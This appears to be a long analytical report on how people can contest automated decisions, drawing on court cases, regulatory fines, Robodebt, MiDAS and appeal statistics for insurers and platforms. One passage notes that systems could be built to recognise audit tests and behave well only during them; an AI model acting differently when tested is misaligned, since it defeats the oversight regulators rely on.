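People who understand a model may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's estimates. But those who could see inside a model were worse at correcting it when its estimate for an unusual flat, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was badly wrong. They apparently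 had too much else to look at, and pointing out that the flat was unusual might have helped more than showing them the formula.

Counterfactual explanations may change behaviour more if they give a range. A bank could write that any income above 42,500 euros would have been enough, instead of naming only that figure. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only explanations with ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid key information about the cases. Every group then followed the AI most of the time, presumably because they had little other information. An applicant who doesn't know what is in her file is in a similar position.

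Showing people their own recorded data still looks like the most promising way to help them find errors, but none of these experiments tested this by putting a false figure in participants' files and counting how many people found it.

### From an intention to an appeal

People who say they would appeal often won't. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then tracked what they did. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. If the same ratio applied to court appeals, explanations would reduce real appeals by less than the Dublin figures suggest.

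The ratio may not hold, because most of those experiments did not involve anything like suing a bank or a government. An average of 5.26 on a seven-point scale doesn't mean that 75 per cent of people would appeal. Unlike an imagined appeal, a real one can take months and risk angering an office that the person still depends on. Research on applicants for public services in the United States and India, described in Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, found that they needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but that fear and a lack of legal knowledge could still stop them.

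People may also react to an explanation differently when a decision has actually gone against them than when they only imagine it. Someone facing eviction will probably read the explanation more closely than a survey participant, and she knows facts about her own case that an invented case leaves out. She might therefore notice a mistake that participants had no chance to find, or she might be too upset to take in the explanation.

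Courts could test whether explanations make people more likely to question a decision by comparing the appeals of people who received different explanations and checking a sample of the rulings that nobody appealed. But the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) concludes that the justice system in England and Wales is introducing AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its full effects on the public.

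## What does a person need besides an explanation to contest a decision?

A person who decides to appeal needs evidence, someone to take it to, a rule for judging it and a way of putting the mistake right. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five points at which a challenge can fail:

| Point of failure | For the refused loan applicant | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | The bank tells her only that it has refused her | Uber suspended drivers' accounts without warning |
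| Reasons without evidence | The bank blames her debts but won't show her the figure it used | Houston's school district moved to dismiss teachers over scores they could not check |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove that half the debt is a namesake's, but nobody will hear her | American courts turned away Uber and Lyft drivers whose contracts required private arbitration |
| A forum without standards | An employee agrees to look again, with no rule about what would change the result | Eric Loomis could dispute his risk score before a judge, but no rule said what would discredit it |
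| Standards without a remedy | The bank admits the mistake and leaves her score as it was | Houston's school district would not promptly correct a score after finding a mistake in it |

Stewart mostly illustrates these failures with invented examples, and some of the real cases fit imperfectly. Arbitration is a kind of forum, though a private one, and Loomis lacked evidence as well as a standard. But the order is useful because each step depends on the ones before it. Legal duties to give reasons mainly address the first failure. The applicant could have an excellent explanation, proof of the mistake, a hearing and a finding in her favour, and still not get the loan.

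### Two courts and two secret formulas

Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, and he scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation.

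Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Citron points out in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Loomis knew about the score but not how Northpointe had arrived at it. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in July 2016, for several reasons given in its opinion (FindLaw, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*). Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, such as his number of previous arrests (12). He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. And the sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

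The 21 answers would have let Loomis discover that an arrest belonged to someone else. But he could not find out how much 12 arrests had raised his score, or whether they should have. The court responded by limiting how judges may use the scores and requiring more warnings. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now include warnings that the developer has withheld the weights, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The court allowed these warnings to be updated as research progresses. They may make a judge more cautious, but she can't learn from them whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. The warning already in Loomis's report had not stopped his judge from citing the scores.

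A concurring justice used the phrase "a significant problem" to describe the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS. Stewart mistakenly quotes it as the court's verdict on the program's secrecy. At the hearing, the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, over that justice's dissent.

Ten months later, a federal court in Texas took a much stricter view of secrecy. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas concerns Houston's school district, which rated teachers by how much their students' test results had grown compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with secret software. In 2012 the district made a low score a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more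 than 15 per cent of the teachers it classed as "ineffective" based on their scores.

A teacher facing dismissal had the right to bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence and address the school board, but she could not find out whether SAS had calculated her score correctly. The district couldn't either, and it did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert failed to reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The software compared teachers with one another, so a mistake about one could affect the others' scores, and checking a single score required the data behind all of them.

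The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's methods were not secret, and the controllers had been able to cross-examine its director. But the urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, so an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge held that the teachers also had to be able to test the accuracy of their scores. If the secrecy of SAS's formula made the district's policy incompatible with due process, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

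In Wisconsin, therefore, the judge could use a score that the defendant could not fully check, whereas in Houston the employer could not keep the formula secret and also dismiss people because of it. The difference is partly explained by the facts, since Loomis's judge said the score had not changed the decision, while Houston had made its scores part of the grounds for dismissal. It is reasonable to demand more evidence the more a decision depends on a score. But this gives organisations a reason to describe every score as just one factor among many, as Houston did, so courts have to look at how the score is actually used.

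The Houston ruling let the teachers' claim about procedure continue towards trial but rejected their other three, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The judge held that the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. Like the SCHUFA claimants in Germany, the teachers got much further by demanding to check a calculation than by challenging the quality of the measure.

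American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports that the district settled after the ruling. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 towards the lawsuit's costs.

### What do 168 cases show?

Stewart looked for a wider pattern in 168 attempts to challenge algorithmic decisions through courts, regulators or other formal channels between 2012 and 2025. An attempt succeeded if it produced a judgment or regulatory finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were unresolved. The other 120 came out as follows:

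| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Only one challenge succeeded without evidence, and it was political. In 2021, California reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, 94 per cent succeeded whether they received a detailed explanation or none. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence, and all four failed. That is too few cases to establish much, but the result fits Stewart's argument that people need to be able to verify what an organisation tells them.

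Stewart does not claim that evidence caused the successes, because the cases that reach a court are not typical. Suppose 1,000 people see their files, 900 find nothing wrong and give up, and 95 of the other 100 win. The court records will show a success rate of 95 per cent, although fewer than one in ten of the people who saw their files won. Selection can also hide failures, since lawyers seldom take cases they cannot prove. Judges may also order disclosure because a case is strong, and the case may then win for reasons other than the disclosed evidence.

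The coding is a more serious weakness. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer about access in 47, which doesn't show that a second person would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they could say only that the system was biased. Specific claims are more likely to succeed however the plaintiff arrived at them, so part of the gap between 97 and 9 per cent may be due to how specific the claims were rather than to access.

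In some of the cases that Stewart counts as successes with full access, access to evidence was what people won, not the reason they won. They include an order in New Jersey to disclose the source code of DNA-analysis software, and drivers' successful claims in the Netherlands for access to information from Uber and Ola.

The failed cases have problems too. All six with full access were lawsuits against online platforms, and Stewart attributes their failure to Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Evidence certainly doesn't help if the law recognises no claim. But courts dismissed at least two of the six, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on the complaints alone, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so it is hard to see how those plaintiffs had full access.

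Stewart's appendix lists 13 failures without access, while the main results count ten. Three of the 13 are the drivers whose contracts required arbitration, so more evidence would not have got them into court. Three others appear elsewhere in the paper as examples of people who had evidence but lost. Stewart also codes Loomis as having no access, although the appendix counts seeing one's own risk score as partial access. The Houston case, which was settled although nobody had managed to verify a score, is not on the list.

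Correcting these entries would probably leave a large gap, but its exact size means little. The better argument for evidence, which doesn't depend on the statistics, is that an applicant cannot dispute a namesake's debt in her file if she has never seen the figure.

### A right to test the system

Stewart's remedy is close to the what-if access proposed by Freiesleben and colleagues and by Huang and Grote, but adds detailed rules. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of her data. The organisation would have to run them on the version of the model that decided her case, and tell her the score, its margin of uncertainty and how she ranked against others. If the organisation had not kept that version, an adjudicator would presume in her favour.

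In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse its decision. A change that moved her by more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for an appeal, even if her score stayed below 0.60.

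An American applicant ran this test without any special right to do so. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's complaint against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, she applied with her real date of birth and was rejected, then submitted an otherwise identical application with a later one and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Her result was unusually clear because the software rejected people above a certain age. Maria's is harder to interpret because her CV also mentions 25 years of experience, which looks odd for someone who graduated in 2011. The program may have reacted to that mismatch as well as to her apparent age.

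Some results will be false alarms. Stewart estimates that about 8 per cent of altered versions would move a person by 20 percentile points or more, a stricter standard than the proposed threshold. If the tests were independent, someone who ran ten would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one such shift (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and someone who used all 50 would almost certainly find one. Nearly all persistent applicants would therefore have grounds for appeal, whether or not anything was wrong. Regulators could reduce false alarms by requiring several related tests to show a shift in the same direction, which Stewart already proposes for suspected discrimination.

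People could also use the tests to learn how to cheat. This matters most for fraud detection, where Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. For ordinary lending or hiring, Stewart points to the American practice of sending paired testers to landlords, which dates from 1968 and has not led to widespread gaming. But a landlord's yes or no reveals much less about how decisions are made than a series of exact scores does.

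An organisation could also cheat by programming its system to recognise a test and behave well during it, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Researchers have already built models that treat artificial applicants differently from real ones. Regulators would need to run their own unannounced tests.

Whether the right would expose trade secrets depends on the model. Stewart calculates that 50 attempts would cover less than 1 per cent of the possibilities for a system with 10 to 50 inputs. Such low coverage protects a complicated model reasonably well, but not a formula as short as the invented bank's. Answering only "loan" or "no loan" would protect the formula better but make the test less useful.

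The risk to other people's privacy is small if the applicant changes only her own data, but it grows if she compares her treatment with theirs. A Houston teacher would have needed the test results of other teachers' students to recalculate her score, and no school should give her those. An independent expert bound by confidentiality could make the comparison for her.

The cost is uncertain, but Stewart expects it to be a single-digit percentage of the cost of deploying a system, partly because few people would use the right to test it. For comparison, Americans dispute about 8 million credit reports a year, equivalent to 4 per cent of consumers with active credit. A right that only confident people used would do little for everyone else. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests and publicly funded services to help people choose what to test.

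### Who decided, and who has the file?

A person has to know whom to ask before she can test or dispute a decision. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied through a portal for a loan under the company's BancoPosta brand. Deutsche Bank, the lender, refused her. In January 2024 she complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that the bank had entered her existing debts and income in a platform it shared with Poste, where her colleagues could see them.

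Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) describes the two decisions that followed on 7 October 2026. The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000. Their contracts described each company as handling data on the other's behalf, but the Garante found that each was responsible for the data in its own right. Each company's privacy notice should therefore have named the other as a recipient of the applicant's data. The bank has six months to revise its notice.

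The bank told the Garante that applicants receive only the final outcome, through Poste, and never see the credit analysis. The bank can enter a reason in a free-text field so that Poste can explain a refusal. The applicant therefore dealt only with Poste, although the bank had made the decision and was the right institution to ask for the analysis.

The complainant objected to the use of her data and wanted it erased, and both companies erased it during the investigation. The Garante did not find that software had made the decision, and it did not examine whether the reasons she got were adequate. Someone who wants to contest a refusal should get a copy of their file before asking for it to be erased, because erasure may destroy their evidence.

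Even the right organisation may not have the records she needs. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. If the supplier has since updated the model, even an honest company might be unable to reconstruct its decision, and she could not use Stewart's testing right. A duty to keep these records would have to apply before anyone complains.

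### What makes human review real?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that no human had reviewed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they could not use their accounts. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions.

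The Uber case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked with its Dutch counterpart, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The same complaints had already led to a €10 million fine, partly because Uber had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to see their own data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. Drivers therefore had trouble getting evidence as well as a person to review their case.

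Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies now include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. Uber also said that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That statement does not cover temporary suspensions, which can still cost a driver weeks of income. The European Data Protection Board's summary confirms that Uber has stopped the violations, but the fine will not repay the drivers even if it stands.

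The outcome of the case depended on the lack of any reviewer, so the ruling gives little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be. A company could appear to comply by paying someone to click "confirm".

A person contesting a decision needs a reviewer with the authority to change it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes draft guidance from 2025 in which the Dutch regulator argued that reviewers must actually be able to overrule the software, and must do so when a case warrants it. Formal authority may not be enough. Houston's school district said its hearing officers could choose whether to consider a teacher's score, but the judge said it "beggars belief" that they could freely disregard the score their district used to identify ineffective teachers.

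Information matters just as much. An employee who rereads the bank's file will see the same debt share of 40 per cent and confirm the refusal, however much authority she has. She needs the applicant's own documents to find the mistake, and she has to be able to rerun the model with 20 per cent to see whether the mistake affected the decision. The judges of Wisconsin's highest court had authority, time and independence, but they could not find out how COMPAS worked.

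Giving reviewers enough time is the most expensive condition to meet. A bank employee who reviews 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read the score but not to compare it with a bank statement. At 20 minutes each, she could review 24 a day, and the bank would need about 17 people to review all 400. A company that automated its decisions to reduce staff has an obvious reason not to hire that many reviewers.

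The reviewer also has to be free to disagree. Houston evaluated principals and other administrators on whether the district had met its goal of removing low-scoring teachers, so defending such a teacher hurt an administrator's own evaluation. A bank would create the same pressure if it paid reviewers more for reversing fewer refusals. Reviewers can also rely too much on the software. People tend to be drawn towards an answer they have already seen, so it may help if reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the score.

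Who benefits from a review depends on when it happens. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of Uber, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Suppose software wrongly selects 100 drivers for suspension, and a careful reviewer would catch 70 of the mistakes. If she reviews every case before the suspensions begin, those 70 drivers lose no work. If she reviews a case only when the driver asks, he has to know that he can ask for a review. PPC Land reports a survey by the authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention. If 60 of the 100 drivers know and half of those ask, she will catch about 21 mistakes, and only after the suspensions have begun.

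An outsider could check human review by looking at how often reviewers overrule the software. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with risk scores in about 10 per cent of cases and encourages them to override the score when they do. A reviewer who has never disagreed in thousands of cases is probably not reviewing them. Even a reviewer who overrules the software in 10 per cent of cases may be choosing the wrong ones. A bank could learn more by adding 100 files with known errors to a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer finds.

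## How much harm do appeals undo?

Even a careful reviewer can correct only the decisions that somebody brings to her. A short formula gives the number of mistakes that remain:

Wrongful decisions left standing = N × e × (1 − a × s)

*N* is the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrongful, *a* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose a welfare office makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5 per cent of them, or 5,000, wrong. If 10 per cent of the people wronged appeal and 80 per cent of those win, appeals correct 400 decisions and leave 4,600 mistakes. Doubling the number of appeals would leave 4,200. Halving the error rate would leave 2,500 before anyone appealed. For appeals alone to reduce the mistakes to 2,500, 62.5 per cent of the people wronged would have to appeal.

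Explanations mainly affect the appeal rate, *a*, and can lower it, as they did among the people in the Dublin experiment who imagined losing in court. Access to evidence and a reviewer with real authority raise the success rate, *s*. But even if every appeal by a wronged person succeeded, 4,500 mistakes would remain.

### Appeals against American health insurers

Many American health insurers have to report how often they deny care and how often they reverse those denials. An insurer can refuse to approve a treatment before the doctor provides it, where such approval is required (prior authorisation), or refuse to pay the claim afterwards.

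*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, covers claims under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the public insurance for older people. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers only care in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay.

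| Denials | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals won | Share of denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-network marketplace claims, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | Just over a third | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or part | 9.3% |
| Nursing facility places, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

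Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, and appeals reversed roughly one in 900 of those denials. Many of the other denials were probably correct, since insurers also deny duplicate claims and claims with missing information.

The newest figures, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), show that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed standard prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in the marketplace. The rate may be higher in Medicare Advantage because a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to review the appeal carefully. The new rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so when an insurer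 reports that none succeeded, readers cannot tell whether it received any.

The figures of 11.5 and 80.7 per cent cover everyone whose request the insurer denied, so they shouldn't be used in the formula as *a* and *s*, which are the rates for people the insurer wronged. A high success rate isn't enough to work out *e* either. In the nursing facility cases, insurers reversed 17 per cent of all denials. That is roughly the share that were wrong if every patient with a good case appealed, but if the patients who never appealed had equally good cases, about 95 per cent were wrong. Some reversals may also have happened because a doctor sent in a missing document, so the original denial may have been reasonable at the time.

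Measuring *e* requires checking denials whether or not anyone appealed them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports an expert review of a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, and estimates that 13 per cent of such denials were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 533,000 of the 4.1 million requests they turned down. Appeals reversed about 380,000 denials that year. If every reversal corrected a wrongful denial, appeals undid 71 per cent of the wrongful denials. If only half did, appeals undid 36 per cent.

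This is a rough calculation from a small, old sample, but both results are far better than the 8 per cent in the welfare example. Doctors can file these appeals for their patients, and they presumably pick the strong cases. Welfare claimants and refused borrowers seldom have a professional to file an appeal for them.

### Which denials involve automation?

None of these appeal rates is broken down by whether the denial was automated, and KFF notes that the public knows little about insurers' automated claims systems. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) describes a survey by regulators in 16 states. Of 76 insurers that sold individual plans, 52 reported using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, and nine reported using or exploring it to deny them.

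The distinction between the two uses is not sharp, because software that approves the easy requests also determines which ones a human will examine. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes how UnitedHealthcare tested such a model in 2021. Reviews became faster and denials rose. The company attributed the additional denials to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. Its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The company maintains that only humans issue final denials. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the software caused the increase.

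Much of the suspicion concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's review. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials when patients appealed. For UnitedHealth's own plans, the rate was 99.7 per cent, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The families of two patients who died have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that naviHealth's nH Predict tool overrode doctors' judgements. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families won access to a wide range of internal documents in March 2026, more than two years after they sued. Another insurer, Cigna, called ProPublica's reporting on its PXDX claims system "biased and incomplete" and said the system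 speeds up payment for routine screenings.

The use of AI is more openly acknowledged in WISeR, a pilot that brought AI-assisted prior authorisation to some services in traditional Medicare in six states in January 2026. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites early figures from Texas, where about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician had reviewed the rest. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved on review, without a formal appeal. These figures come from press reports and cover only the first months in one state. In June, a letter released by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) complained that the agency running Medicare had not yet published comprehensive data.

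### Appeals against social media platforms

The European Union requires reasons for automated decisions on a much larger scale in content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally tell the user why and whether it used automated means. Users can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint.

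Users appealed 165 million decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). No court could have handled nearly that many cases. Complaining takes little effort, and a user rarely needs to collect evidence because the platform already has the post.

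Even so, platforms issue billions of these statements of reasons a year, many of them about things like shop listings, and users contest only a small fraction. We also can't tell from the 30 per cent how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong. A platform may also reverse a decision too readily and restore a post that did break its rules.

Users whose complaints a platform rejects can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026), but few do. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, puts the number of cases that such bodies reviewed at just over 1,800, about one for every 64,000 complaints that the platforms had rejected.

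### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on faulty arithmetic. Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, calculates each fortnight's benefits from what a person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the earnings people reported with the yearly incomes employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, the software divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights the person had worked, or across the whole year if the employer's record covered it.

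Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and claims benefits, then gets a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. She reports all of this truthfully. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and sends her a bill.

Before Robodebt, staff did more to check such mismatches, such as asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The first letters asked people to confirm or update their income online, but didn't properly explain what would happen if they didn't, and left out the dedicated helpline's number. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended clearer letters and better help. The department improved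 both but kept averaging people's incomes for more than two years.

Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The government did not challenge his rulings at a higher level, where it might have lost publicly, and it did not apply them to anyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's level, so other people who got bills were unlikely to hear of them.

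Two women then went to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. In November 2019 the department stopped relying on averaging alone, and a few days later it conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised refunds.

The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Publishing that advice would have helped much more than a clearer letter, because a lawyer could have used it to challenge every debt at once. In September 2025 the government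 agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, an automated system, in October 2013. MiDAS went further than Robodebt by also accusing people of fraud. It looked for conflicts between claimants' information and employers', and it could spread a person's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly pay. These methods could make an honest mistake, or even a correct report, look like fraud.

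The system then sent the person a questionnaire, which asked whether she had intentionally given false information but did not properly explain why the agency suspected her. She had ten days to reply. If she didn't, the software could find her guilty of fraud without human involvement. Many people never saw the questions because the agency had sent them to online accounts they had stopped checking after they stopped claiming benefits. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment and interest. The state collected it from wages and tax refunds, which is how some people first learned of the accusation. By then, the 30-day appeal period had often passed.

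Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and that summer the agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases by itself. In early 2017 the agency agreed in a settlement to review past cases. It found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human involvement may not explain the gap, but an error rate of 44 per cent still makes it a poor safeguard.

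At the rates in the welfare example, appeals would have corrected about 2,700 of the roughly 34,000 wrongful automated findings. The review covered people who had never appealed, but it finished almost four years after the system started, and those who wanted compensation had to wait longer. Michigan's highest court did not rule until 2022 that they could seek it, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

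### Delay, lasting harm and unequal appeals

The formula treats a wrongful decision that the office corrects after three years as if it had never happened. Suppose each of the 5,000 wrongful decisions in the welfare example would deprive someone of support for 24 months, and each appeal takes six months. The 400 people who win avoid 18 months without support. Appeals correct 8 per cent of the mistakes but prevent only 6 per cent of the months without support. Back payments can replace the money, but they can't restore a flat that someone lost while waiting.

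In medicine, even a short delay can do lasting harm. A patient who is ready to move from hospital to a nursing facility needs the place immediately. DLA Piper (2026) points out that under WISeR, an appeal against an unfavourable prior authorisation decision is possible only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. If the provider won't risk working unpaid, the patient goes without treatment and there is no claim to appeal. Some harm cannot be reversed on appeal. The royal commission on Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

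An average appeal rate also doesn't show who appeals. Suppose half of the 5,000 wronged people are confident with paperwork, and 18 per cent of them appeal, while only 2 per cent of the other half do. The average is still 10 per cent and appeals still correct 400 decisions, but 360 of the corrections go to the confident half and 40 to the rest. Some groups are also less likely to know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey by KFF, 58 per cent of people with Medicare knew that they could take a dispute with their insurer to a government agency or independent expert, compared with 45 per cent of those with Medicaid and 34 per cent of those with marketplace plans. An office that looks for faults only in the appeals it receives will therefore mostly fix the faults that affect people who are better able to appeal.

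### When one appeal can help everyone

The formula treats every case as separate, but a successful appeal can expose a fault that affects thousands of other people, as Deanna Amato's did. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes come from one faulty rule. At the same rates, 240 of those 3,000 people appeal and win. If the office reverses only those 240 decisions, it will make another 3,000 mistakes next year. If it traces the wins to the rule, fixes it and reopens the old cases, those 240 appeals lead to 3,000 corrected decisions and prevent 3,000 mistakes every year after that. Appeals could then do more good than halving the error rate.

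Carney's rulings in 2017 could have had that effect, but the department treated each as a problem with one person's debt. Appeals can reveal a fault only if the organisation records why it reversed each decision and which software version and data produced the original decision. American insurers' published reasons for denying claims are far too vague for this. In the 2024 marketplace data, 36 per cent of the reasons were listed as "other" and 25 per cent as administrative.

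An analyst also has to look for patterns in these records, and should quickly notice if 240 of 400 successful appeals involve the same calculation. She should also check a random sample of uncontested decisions, since a fault may mainly affect people who don't appeal. In the welfare example, a sample of 400 would contain about 18 mistakes, enough to show that the appeals had revealed only a small share of the total.

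An organisation can use the same analysis to avoid appeals without making many fewer mistakes. In late 2022 and early 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. They said the aim was to make the right decision early, which would be good for patients if it applied to everyone. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the company might concentrate on the patients likely to appeal. If the welfare office did this perfectly, it would approve the 500 wronged people who were going to complain but not the other 4,500, and there would be no more appeals to show that anything was wrong.

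Finally, someone must have a duty to repair the system and reopen past cases, because an organisation that saves money through its mistakes has little reason to do so voluntarily. A regulator can impose that duty if it has the data. After the 2022 audit, the inspector general recommended clearer guidance, better audits and action to address the causes of errors, and the agency that runs Medicare had carried out all three by July 2025. In the nursing facility report, the inspector general asked the agency to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them, and to fix whatever was going wrong in the first reviews. The agency did not explicitly agree or disagree with the recommendation to fix the first reviews. But it is testing more detailed data collection this year, and KFF reports that it expects to extend this to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027.

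## Is an explanation owed even if it makes nothing safer?

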